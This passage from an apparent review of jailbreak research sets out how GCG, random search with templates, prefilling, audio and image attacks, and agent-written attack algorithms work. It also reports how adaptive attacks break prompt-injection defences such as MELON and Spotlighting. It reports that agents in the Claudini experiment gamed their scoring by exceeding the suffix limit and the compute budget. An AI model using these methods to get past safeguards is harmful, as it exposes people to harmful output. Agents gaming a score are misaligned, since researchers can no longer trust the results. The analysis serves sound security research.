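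Later work restricts the image in order to make it transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, rotate, resize and move the image at random during the optimization and penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Fine noise does not survive this treatment, so the search favours larger patterns such as letters and shapes. They also replace the target-string loss with one that rewards any output close in meaning to the target:

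$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - \cos(\mu_t, e_t)\big)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average embedding of the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities, and $e_t$ is a weighted average of the embeddings of the remaining target tokens.

Cui and colleagues built attack images using one open model and report substantially higher success on other models than earlier gradient-based attacks achieved. They tested six open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). This weakens the conclusion that image attacks hardly transfer, and it fits the explanation that earlier attacks transferred poorly because they had too much freedom. All three commercial models are small and well behind the best models of late 2026, so the result does not show how the best models would respond.

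### Attacks through sound

Sound is continuous too, and attackers can optimize it in nearly the same way. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) treats the attack as a search for a small change $\delta$ to a recording $x$ that makes a chosen reply opening $r$ as likely as possible, while the accompanying text $t$ stays fixed:

$$\max_{\delta}\; p(r \mid x + \delta,\, t)$$

The attacker needs the model's weights, as in the image attacks of 2023. *GRM* (2026) describes a single change that the attacker can add to any recording. Its developers converted 520 harmful requests into speech, optimized the change on 80 percent of them and kept the rest for testing. *Acoustic Interference* (2026) surveys earlier attacks, including some that optimize a short audio clip to play before or after any spoken request.

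These attacks extend the evidence about continuous inputs to another kind of encoder, but they leave the same gap between vectors and text. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) concludes that spoken style influences commercial speech models, whose weights are private, more efficiently than direct changes to the sound. Adding control over wording and tone of voice to an existing audio attack, AdvWave, raised its success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime from 87.00 to 96.33 percent on one set of harmful requests, with the same attack budget. The conclusion may not apply to white-box attacks, which rely on gradients that an attacker cannot compute through GPT-4o.

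## Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the first text optimizer to succeed widely on aligned models

Carlini and colleagues published their conjecture about better text attacks in June 2023. A month later, Zou and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to confirm it for two aligned open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers. GCG was a small change to AutoPrompt, a 2020 prompt search method. *Claudini* (2026) counts more than 30 later methods that descend from GCG.

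### One round of the search

GCG leaves the user's request as it is and appends a suffix, at first just a row of punctuation marks. Each round changes one token of the suffix:

1. Compute the gradient of the target-string loss with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position. A single backward pass gives all of them.
2. At each position $i$, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the most negative gradient entries: $\mathcal{X}_i = \text{Top-}k\big(-\nabla_{e_{x_i}} \mathcal{L}\big)$.
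3. Make $B$ copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a random position and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every copy to measure its actual loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

The attack uses the gradient only to choose which token swaps to test, so a poor estimate usually just wastes a test. It chooses the next suffix only from the modified copies, not the current suffix, so if every copy is worse, it still moves to the best of them.

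*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) explains that "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time. It also notes that the model's software may split an attacker's text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. GCG therefore discards candidates that change in this way, unless that would leave none.

Zou and colleagues' target was an opening sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. A single agreeable word would be easier to reach, but a suffix could reach it by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke instead. GCG suffixes sometimes change the subject even with the longer target. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), a suffix optimized on 25 harmful requests made two Qwen2.5 models comply, but their answers were about topics such as comic-book characters and fitness.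 Both models' average harmfulness scores were below 0.05, compared with 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B under the same attack.

### What a run costs

The standard settings are a 20-token suffix, a shortlist of 256 tokens for each position and 512 tests per step. The shortlists contain $20 \times 256 = 5{,}120$ swaps, less than 1 percent of the roughly 640,000 possible with a vocabulary of 32,000. Each step tests about a tenth of the shortlisted swaps. A run of 500 steps takes the 256,000 forward passes counted earlier, plus 500 gradient computations. Jain and colleagues' budget of 513,000 evaluations for two models matches this count if each gradient counts as one evaluation ($2 \times 500 \times 513$). *HarmBench* (2024) reports 20 minutes per request on one A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters, so 100 requests would take about 33 hours.

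GCG can also search for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. To do this, it sums the gradients and losses over several requests, after limiting the size of each gradient so that no single request dominates. The search begins with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. With 25 requests, each step takes 12,800 forward passes instead of 512, but the attacker can reuse the finished suffix on new requests without searching again.

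### The change that mattered

Shin and colleagues had already combined a gradient shortlist with exact tests in AutoPrompt. But AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all of a step's tests there, while GCG spreads the same number of tests over every position.

Suppose that, late in a search, only two of the 20 positions have any swap that would help, and each of the two has five such swaps on its shortlist. AutoPrompt can improve the suffix only if it picks one of those two positions, a 10 percent chance. GCG has 10 helpful swaps among its 5,120 and tests a random tenth of them, so the chance that it tests at least one is about

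$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If every position had several helpful swaps, both methods would almost always find one.

Zou and colleagues compared the attacks on Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. In one test, the attack had to make the model write one of 100 harmful strings exactly, with a 20-token user message. The strings in their collection averaged 16 tokens. In the other, the attack added a 20-token suffix to each of 100 harmful requests and succeeded if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

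| Attack | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | Harmful request, Vicuna | Harmful request, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

The exact-string results are the clearest evidence that the older text attacks were weak, because the compared attacks used the same models, target strings and number of tokens and differed only in their search method. The earlier evidence came from GPT-2, a small model with no alignment training, and from image attacks, which used a different kind of input. Scoring the exact-string results also requires no judge, because success means matching the target string exactly.

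In the earlier notation, $r$ is the same for all four attacks on a given model, so the differences in success must come from $d$. GCG's result on Llama 2 shows that at least 57 percent of the strings had a working prompt, so AutoPrompt found one for at most $3/57$, or about 5 percent, of those strings. On Vicuna the limit is $25/88$, or 28 percent. Llama 2 could resist on at most 43 percent of the strings, but an evaluation using only the three older attacks would have put the figure at 97 percent.

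The comparison with GBDA and PEZ is less even than the one with AutoPrompt. Those two attacks optimized 16 candidates for 500 steps, or 8,000 gradient computations per string. Even if a gradient takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, that is less than a tenth of GCG's budget. AutoPrompt had the same nominal budget as GCG, but a single shortlist of 256 tokens allows only 256 different swaps per step. Unless its shortlist was longer than the stated 256 tokens, at least half of its 512 tests per step were repeats.

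Exact matching also magnifies a difference in search quality, because one wrong token makes the whole string count as a failure. On Vicuna, AutoPrompt reached an average loss of 0.5 and GCG reached 0.1. If these are averages per token, as is usual, a typical target token had a probability of about 61 percent with AutoPrompt and 90 percent with GCG.

For harmful requests, the choice of target seems to have mattered as much as the search method. AutoPrompt succeeded on 95 percent of requests to Vicuna, almost as many as GCG. In June, the better of the two older attacks had made Vicuna write a chosen toxic phrase only 8 percent of the time. The experiments differ in several ways, but an opening that agrees to help is probably an easier target than an insult. On Llama 2, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45 percent of requests and GCG on 56 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap was much larger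 when each attack had to find one suffix for 25 requests. On 100 new requests to Llama 2, GCG's suffix succeeded 84 percent of the time and AutoPrompt's 35 percent.

*HarmBench* repeated the comparison with its own requests and judge and found the same ranking. On Vicuna 7B, GCG succeeded on 90.0 percent of standard requests and AutoPrompt on 75.5 percent. On Llama 2 7B, the figures were 34.5 and 17.0 percent. PEZ and GBDA succeeded on 18.2 and 16.3 percent of the Vicuna requests, both below the 21.5 percent that succeeded with no attack. *HarmBench* left out ARCA because ARCA's published code did not work well for targets longer than a few tokens.

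### How much the gradient adds

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports a test of GCG's other ingredient, the gradient shortlist. The test used 50 prompt-injection cases of the kind used to evaluate SecAlign, with a one-word target. One version of the attack drew its 512 candidates per step from gradient shortlists and the other from random ones. Everything else was the same, including the starting suffix. Single runs often differed a lot, but the two versions reached almost the same average loss over five starting points per case.

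In that setting, the exact tests accounted for nearly all of the attack's performance. The result may not apply to ordinary jailbreaks, because the gradient may be less useful on some models and targets than on others. Cardoso and colleagues found the gradient noisy but informative on a different task. If the gradient adds little, that would help explain GCG's advantage over AutoPrompt, because the number of positions an attack tries would matter more than how well it ranks the tokens at one position.

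Better search also made attack text more effective at a distance from the model's answer. ARCA had almost stopped working on LLaMA when its text came before the question. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) ran GCG in both positions on 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna, it succeeded 91 percent of the time when its text came after the request and 83 percent when it came before. On Llama 2, the rates were 40 percent after and 35 percent before. On Qwen2.5 7B, GCG did better before the request, at 60 percent against 45. The models and targets differ from those of 2023, but these results make it more likely that ARCA failed at a distance because its search was poor.

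### Why Llama 2 looked more robust than Vicuna

The same attack succeeded much less often on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, and part of that difference surely reflects greater robustness in Llama 2. *HarmBench* notes that Llama 2's developers trained it through several rounds of attacks written by people. Without an attack, Llama 2 7B complied with none of the standard requests, while Vicuna 7B complied with about a fifth. The two models are the same size, so size cannot explain the difference. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports lower success on larger models, but its three models came from different families. *HarmBench* compared sizes within six families and found no such pattern.

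But GCG's 56 percent does not mean that Llama 2 was robust on the other 44 percent of requests. The universal suffix succeeded on 84 percent of new requests from the same collection, so working suffixes existed for about that share. The separate searches, one for each request, therefore found at most about two thirds of what was there. (*HarmBench* found the universal version weaker than separate searches on Llama 2, at 20.0 percent, so the advantage is not general. The inference needs only the successes that Zou and colleagues recorded.)

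According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024), Sitawarin and colleagues increased GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B from 56 to 80 percent by changing the loss and the target. They replaced the usual loss with one whose gradient vanishes less easily, and they adjusted the target to match Llama 2's tendency to start replies with a space.

Other researchers who ran GCG on the same two kinds of model measured very different rates:

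| Test | Vicuna | Llama 2 7B | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 99% | 56% | A reasonable attempt to comply |
| *HarmBench* | 90.0% | 34.5% | Verdict of a classifier trained for the task |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 91% | 40% | Verdict of GPT-4 |
| *JailbreakBench* | 80% (13B version) | 3% | Verdict of Llama 3 70B |

*JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, attributes its lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Its developers also tested a word-matching judge from Zou and colleagues, which wrongly flagged 64.2 percent of harmless replies. The 2023 rates for harmful requests may therefore be too high, though the exact-string results do not have this problem.

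However, GCG's poor result on Llama 2 in *JailbreakBench* cannot be due to a strict judge, because random search with a hand-written template succeeded on 90 percent of the same requests, with the same model and judge. GCG found a working input for at most about one in thirty of the requests that had one.

### Why suffixes failed on Claude 2

Zou and colleagues could not compute gradients for commercial models, so they optimized suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open chat model, and then tried them on the commercial models. They tested 388 new requests and counted a request as a success if any of their suffixes worked on it. The suffixes succeeded on 86.6 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, 66.0 percent to Google's PaLM 2, 47.9 percent to Claude 1 and 46.9 percent to GPT-4, but only 2.1 percent to Claude 2.

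This was a static attack on Claude 2, because nobody had searched for inputs that worked on that model. The rate depends on how many weaknesses Claude 2 shares with Vicuna and Guanaco, so it can be misleading. Suffixes that Eddoubi and colleagues optimized on Vicuna worked on none of the 100 requests to Llama 2, but GCG succeeded on 40 when run directly on Llama 2.

Zou and colleagues explain the differences between companies by noting that Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, and that attacks on image classifiers are known to transfer well between a model and its imitations. They suggest training a similar imitation of Claude and attacking that. The success rate on commercial models also depends on when the search stops. In one run, it rose during the first half and then fell, apparently because the suffix had become too specific to the open models.

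A filter may have stopped some requests before Claude 2 processed them. Zou and colleagues believed that Claude's chat website had such a filter but that the programming interface did not. *HarmBench* describes filters in the programming interface that researchers could not switch off, and concludes that nobody could directly measure the model's own robustness.

Claude 2 resisted not only transferred suffixes but also PAIR, an attack that adapts to the target's replies. In *HarmBench*, PAIR succeeded on only 2.0 percent of standard requests to Claude 2, compared with 38.5 percent for one version of GPT-4. This result is better evidence of robustness than a failed transfer, but it applies to the model and its filters together, and PAIR is a fairly weak attack on Llama 2 as well.

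Manual prompting also got harmful answers that the suffixes alone had not. Zou and colleagues got one from Claude 2 by first playing a word game that replaced the key terms of the request, and then adding a suffix. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked.

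## Random search and attack algorithms written by AI agents

In early 2024, Llama 2 and Claude still had a reputation for robustness. GCG had succeeded on about half of the harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and suffixes copied from other models had almost never worked on Claude 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues then reached a 100 percent attack success rate on both Llama 2 7B and Claude 2.0. They used a simpler search than GCG for Llama 2 and other methods for Claude. On several models, though, most or all of the attacks' success came from a hand-written template or a feature of the company's API.

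### Starting from an easier request

Random search uses no gradients. The attacker puts the harmful request inside a template, a long set of written instructions about how to reply, and adds a suffix of 25 tokens. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random place in the suffix and replace a few neighbouring tokens with random ones.
2. Run the model and read off the probability that its reply starts with a chosen agreeable word.
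3. Keep the change if that probability went up, and undo it otherwise.

The search runs for up to 10,000 steps and can restart up to ten times. It lowers the loss on a target string of only one token and relies on the template to steer the rest of the reply. The attacker needs only the probabilities of the first output token, not the model's weights. OpenAI's interface gave these probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough. But identical queries returned slightly different probabilities, which made it harder to tell whether a change had helped.

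On Llama 2 7B, the template alone worked on none of the 50 requests, and adding random search raised the success rate to about 50 percent. Andriushchenko and colleagues then started the search on harder requests with a suffix that had worked on an easier one, a method they call self-transfer. This raised the success rate to 100 percent.

The template, model, judge and search method were the same in both runs, so the better start accounts for the difference. If GPT-4 judged the replies correctly, a working input existed for every request, but the search from an ordinary start found one for only about half of the requests. The better start also shortened the search to fewer than 200 steps for most requests on Llama 3 8B, where 4,000 steps took 21 minutes on one A100 GPU.

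GCG had scored 54 percent on the same 50 requests, so random search from an ordinary start did no better, even with the template. Llama 2 was vulnerable on all 50 requests, but the inputs that worked every time included the template, while GCG added 20 tokens to a plain request. Some of the requests GCG failed on may therefore have had no working 20-token suffix for it to find.

A test of suffix length gives more direct evidence that random search itself was weak. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on Google's Gemma 7B with suffixes of different lengths. Beyond about 25 tokens, the probability of the agreeable word fell on average, even though a longer suffix gives the attacker far more strings to choose from. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. With 60 tokens, the model also often wrote the agreeable word and then answered an unrelated request.

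### What the template and the interface contributed

The template's contribution varied enormously between models:

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search and a better start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | – | 100% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is missing from the table because the template alone succeeded on all 50 requests. That is less surprising than it sounds, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had chosen the template's rules one by one to maximize success on GPT-3.5. The same template failed completely on GPT-4o, and random search barely improved it. They then rewrote it by hand, using GPT-4o's output probabilities on one example as a guide. (R2D2, the model trained against GCG, also needed a different template, and there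 a better start hardly helped.)

People had therefore done part of the search before the program started, and the program's running time doesn't include their work. Boreiko and colleagues similarly point out that measuring an attack's computation understates the total if the attack relies on ready-made prompts and suffixes. By that measure, a list of finished jailbreaks would appear to need no computation.

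Random search was impossible on Claude because Anthropic's interface did not reveal probabilities, but the interface let developers write the first words of Claude's reply, a feature called prefilling. GCG and random search have to find a suffix that makes a model begin with agreeable words, whereas prefilling inserts them directly. Combined with the template, prefilling produced a 100 percent success rate on every Claude model in the main comparison, with no search. Claude 2.1 was the most resistant. A single attempt succeeded on only 14 percent of requests, and the reported 100 percent is probably too high, as noted earlier.

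Prefilling lets the attacker write the text right before the model's output, which ordinary chat users can't do. Its success shows that Claude would continue a harmful answer, but not that a user message could make it start one. The alternative, reusing suffixes found on GPT-4 together with the template, never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus, even with 100 attempts. The experiments therefore don't establish whether an ordinary message could have succeeded on these two models.

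Attacks on Claude 2.0 succeeded without prefilling, but random search contributed little. With the whole template in the user's message, 6 percent of requests succeeded on the first attempt. Moving most of the template into the system prompt raised this to 92 percent. A similar prompt that also had a suffix optimized on GPT-4 succeeded 90 percent of the time, so the suffix made no visible difference.

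Ben-Tov and Sharif measured the effects of the template and the suffix search separately on a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They scored the harmfulness of replies to 100 requests that were not used in the optimization. With a row of exclamation marks as the suffix, the average score was 2 percent. Putting the same row inside the template raised it to 72 percent, and optimizing the suffix added at most about 6 points. But they optimized each suffix for one request and scored it on others, so the search may help more on the request for which the suffix was optimized.

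### Later optimizers at equal compute

Most later work kept GCG's basic procedure and tried to waste fewer tests. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, made three changes. The first addresses the gradient's poor estimates for distant tokens. If $g_b$ is the gradient's score for replacing token $a$ with token $b$, where low is good, the attack adds a penalty for the distance between their embeddings:

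$$\hat{g}_b = g_b + \lambda \lVert e_b - e_a \rVert$$

The gradient's ranking of shortlisted swaps scored only 0.044 for agreement with their true ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. The penalty raised this to 0.285, which is still low. The second change tests high-ranked swaps more often instead of choosing evenly from the shortlist. The third keeps a record of tested suffixes, since about 6 percent of GCG's tests repeated earlier ones.

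With 32,000 tests per request, Faster-GCG averaged 69.5 percent across five open models, compared with 65.8 percent for GCG. On Llama 2 7B, Faster-GCG scored 66.0 percent with 32,000 tests, about the same as GCG's 65.5 percent with 256,000. With 256,000 tests, Faster-GCG reached only 67.2 percent. Its changes to GCG therefore save a lot of computation on Llama 2 but barely improve the results of a long search.

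A version that used twice as many tokens and could also place them before the request averaged 78.1 percent. Random search had done worse with longer suffixes, so a better optimizer may be able to benefit from the extra tokens. Placing tokens before the request may also account for some of the gain.

Researchers usually test new optimizers under their own conditions, so Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimizers under the same compute limit. Over 180 runs of each, PAL, a variant of GCG that samples its candidates slightly differently, had the best average rank, at about 3. MAC, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, averaged 3.5, and GCG averaged 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant, but MAC's was not. When Ben-Tov and Sharif added a combination of PAL and MAC, it ranked first, though it was statistically tied with both.

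RAL, a version of PAL, replaces the gradient with random numbers. Its average rank was about 5, which was not statistically different from GCG's. This agrees with the earlier prompt-injection test, in which random shortlists worked as well as gradient ones. At least for jailbreaks, testing many swaps matters more than choosing them with a gradient.

The target and the starting point mattered more than the details of the loss. Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the same optimizer and changed one other part of the attack at a time, again scoring each suffix on new requests. Changing the loss brought no consistent gain. Replacing the standard target with the opening of a real answer, written by a copy of the model that no longer refused, raised the median score by more than half. Starting from hand-written text instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, but the results varied a lot between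 runs.

The choice of target and starting suffix can lower the loss substantially before a search begins. In *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the average loss for Llama 3 8B was 3.13 with the standard target and no suffix. A target that matched the way Llama 3 usually opens its replies lowered it to 1.26, and a hand-written starting suffix brought it down to 0.54. Some of that drop only reflects an easier target, and a lower loss on a different string doesn't guarantee a more harmful answer.

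Sun and colleagues trained a language model to write suffixes, using its own successful attempts as training data. It succeeded on 68 percent of requests to Llama 3 with one attempt per request, and on nearly all of them within 50 attempts. Training took up to two days on eight A100 GPUs, after which the model could write many suffixes in a few seconds.

### Giving the work to AI agents

*Claudini* describes an experiment in which AI agents took over the slow, repetitive work of trying out combinations of targets, starting points and search settings. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had the code and results of 33 published attacks and a script that scored any new algorithm under a fixed compute budget. It wrote a new algorithm, ran it and studied the result, then repeated this process about 100 times. The agent wrote only the programs that search for adversarial text, not the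 text itself.

In the main benchmark, an attack had to find a 15-token prompt that made the model write 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, rather than harmful content. The prompt contained no other text. Because random strings have no meaning, an attack couldn't rely on phrases the model already tended to write or on tricks that suppress refusals. The score was the model's loss on the target.

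The benchmark is also a known-answer test, like the GPT-2 cases of 2023, because a 15-token prompt has room for the 10 target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a related shortcut within eight attempts. It put the target into the starting prompt and reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers left this result out of the main comparison because copying the answer into the prompt is not a better way to search. But the result confirms that prompts with a very low loss exist, at least on that model, so an optimizer that stops at a much higher loss has searched badly.

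The agent's best algorithm reached an average loss of 0.26 on held-out targets for Qwen2.5 7B. An earlier attack, the best of 25 methods after automatic tuning with 100 trials each, had a loss of 2.45. If these are averages per token, as their size suggests, a typical target token had a probability of about 77 percent with the agent's algorithm and 9 percent with the earlier attack.

The advantage was much smaller on average across five models. In the table, I-GCG is a later variant of GCG, and its tuned version had the lowest average loss of the earlier methods:

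| Model | GCG | GCG, tuned | I-GCG, tuned | Agent's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 5.32 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.55 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.68 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.72 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 3.26 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent had developed its algorithm on the first three models, yet the algorithm did worse than ordinary GCG on Llama 2. The result on Llama 3 is better evidence of a general improvement, because neither the agent nor the automatic tuning had used that model. No algorithm was best on every model. On Llama 2, even the lowest loss in the table corresponds to a probability of about 5 percent for a typical target token. If solutions exist on Llama 2 as they do on Qwen, text optimizers were still missing many of them in 2026, at least with this budget.

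On this benchmark, random search ran without its template, prepared suffixes and one-word target, and it averaged 12.33, far behind GCG's 4.43. It is therefore a poor optimizer, and it had succeeded on every request to Llama 2 because those aids made the problem easy. All four gradient-free methods in the comparison averaged above 10, so gradients seem to help more with arbitrary strings than with jailbreaks.

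Attacks can rank very differently on random targets and on jailbreaks. Faster-GCG averaged about 10.8 on random targets, much worse than GCG, although Li and colleagues had found it better than GCG at jailbreaks. The tests may have used different versions of the algorithm.

### Known parts in a new combination

The agent's best algorithm belongs to the same family as GBDA and PEZ, which had done poorly against chat models. It optimizes mixtures of tokens with ordinary gradient descent. Most of the method comes from an earlier attack called ADC, which limits how many tokens each mixture may contain:

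$$S = 2^{\bar{w}}$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is a running average of how many target tokens the model currently gets wrong. When $\bar{w}$ is 10, each position can combine at most 1,024 tokens. The limit falls to 8 tokens when $\bar{w}$ is 3, and to a single token when it is 0. At every step, the attack also builds a real prompt from the token with the largest weight at each position, measures its loss, and keeps the best prompt found so far.

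ADC narrows the mixtures gradually, so gradient descent has a chance to repair the damage that converting them to tokens would otherwise do. The agent combined ADC with another published attack's trick of weakening some gradient signals inside the network, then tried dozens of settings. A second agent, running on Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and did about as well on Qwen.

*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning published methods, and the few new ideas were mainly ways to perturb a search that had stopped improving. The library of earlier attacks was essential. When Claude started with only GCG and internet access, its best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library.

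The agents also exploited the scoring. In another run, once Claude had run out of real improvements, it lengthened the suffix past the limit, searched for random seeds that happened to score well, and started each search from the previous best suffix. Reusing a suffix is a legitimate attack, as self-transfer shows, but here it let the agent get around the compute budget. The training loss fell sharply without a matching gain on held-out cases, so the training score alone would have misled a researcher.

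### From random tokens to a hardened model

The researchers next tried the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model adversarially trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The attack had to make the model write one harmless word instead of doing what the user asked. In 50 test cases, the best of the tuned earlier attacks succeeded 82 percent of the time, and the best agent-written algorithms succeeded 100 percent of the time. The agents had not developed these algorithms on this model or on prompt injection. On the 8-billion-parameter version, Claude's algorithm reached 84 percent and Kimi's reached 92 percent.

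A working input therefore existed in all 50 cases on the larger model, including nine that the best earlier attack had missed. But the researchers fed the suffixes to the model directly as tokens. Some may split into different tokens when typed as text, so a real attacker's success rate could be lower. The earlier attack's 82 percent success rate was already enough to show, without agents, that the model was not robust.

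The agents' algorithms also beat the earlier ones against an open safeguard model, which screens messages for harmful content.

*AutoRISE* (2026) describes another agent that rewrites attack programs, and its strategies worked across five families of models. The agent did better when it could change more of the attack. It did worst when adjusting settings, better when working from a library of strategies, and best when rewriting the whole program. That comparison used only GPT-4.1 as the target, so these differences could be larger or smaller on stronger models.

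## Whether defences hold when the attack is fitted to them

R2D2 is a model with 7 billion parameters that the developers of HarmBench trained to withstand Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Against GCG the training worked. Andriushchenko and colleagues set HarmBench's results for R2D2 beside their own:

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6% | HarmBench |
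| PAIR | 48% | HarmBench |
| TAP, a branching version of PAIR | 61% | HarmBench |
| Standard template | 8% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Standard template, random search and a better start | 12% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Template with an example to imitate | 90% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| The same template with random search | 100% | Andriushchenko and colleagues |

HarmBench used different requests and a different judge, so the best comparison is between the 12 and 90 percent results. R2D2 had learned to refuse one prompt structure, a request followed by an adversarial suffix. The template that worked shows the model an example of unsafe behaviour and encourages it to continue in the same way. This template worked less well on Llama 2, so it happened to suit R2D2 and was not simply a stronger attack.

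A request counts as vulnerable if any permitted input works on it. Let $s_j$ be the share of requests on which inputs of form $j$ work. The share $r$ with some working input is then at least as large as the largest of these:

$$r \ge \max_j s_j$$

Training that cuts one attack form's success rate $s_j$ to 6 percent still leaves the overall rate $r$ at 90 percent or more if another form works that often. Adversarial training for images avoided this problem because the whole set of permitted pixel changes could be defined and searched. R2D2's training searched only the suffixes that GCG could find. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adversarial training against prompt injection is also brittle if its examples cover too few attack strategies.

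### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested whether other published defences had the same problem. Three of their twelve defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three retrain the model. Four add a separate classifier that screens for attacks, and two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. For each defence they picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed:

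- The gradient attack was ordinary GCG.
- The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model that proposed a text, saw the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then adjusted the attacker's weights towards whatever had scored well.
- The search attack had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A second model gave each attempt a score from 1 to 10, so the search could build on partial progress.
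- The human attackers were the participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in documents, rose from a reported 2 percent with static attacks to 96 percent with the search attack. The rate against Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text with special delimiters, rose from as low as 1 percent to above 95 percent. The rate against MELON rose from zero to 89 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

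Attacks on MELON also show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same action. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about MELON. With a full description, it soon found texts that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95 percent.

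The results for two of the models, on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, include a row with no defence:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeated user request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI classifier | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
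| PIGuard classifier | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard classifier | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor classifier | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Any new defence tested on that model with that attack would have had a perfect score, whether or not it worked.

Some of the defences helped a little. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on both models, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 to 39 percent. Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, a drop unlikely to be due to chance over 80 scenarios, although Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences added no robustness. They expect that several independent runs per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too. This is plausible because single runs varied a lot, but they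 did not test it.

### Readable text did most of the damage

Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and recommend the other three kinds. They ran GCG against only one defence, RPO, a protective prompt that its developers had found by gradient search. GCG succeeded against RPO 96 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning 98 percent. Ordinary sentences written by language models or people broke the other eleven defences. Many successful injections presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, or imitated a message from the system.

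This result only partly supports each of the first two views. Carlini and colleagues had conjectured that better attacks would expose aligned models, and the defences were much weaker than they had looked. But the improvement in attacks came mostly from attackers that write sentences, and little of it from better optimizers over tokens. Jain and colleagues were right that searching over tokens is hard, but this gave the defences very little protection because an attacker does not have to search that way. The original evaluations went wrong partly because their optimizers were weak, and partly because researchers had reused fixed lists of old attacks or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence.

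In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted GCG and TAP to agents that use tools and compared the two. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, TAP's readable injections succeeded 45.2 percent of the time and GCG's 24.1 percent. They attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimization under a reasonable compute budget, so the token search was still weak in 2026. TAP also had an advantage because it used a much stronger model, GPT-5, to write its attacks. Neither method did well against GPT-5. TAP succeeded about 5 percent of the time, and injections optimized on the small open models did not transfer to it.

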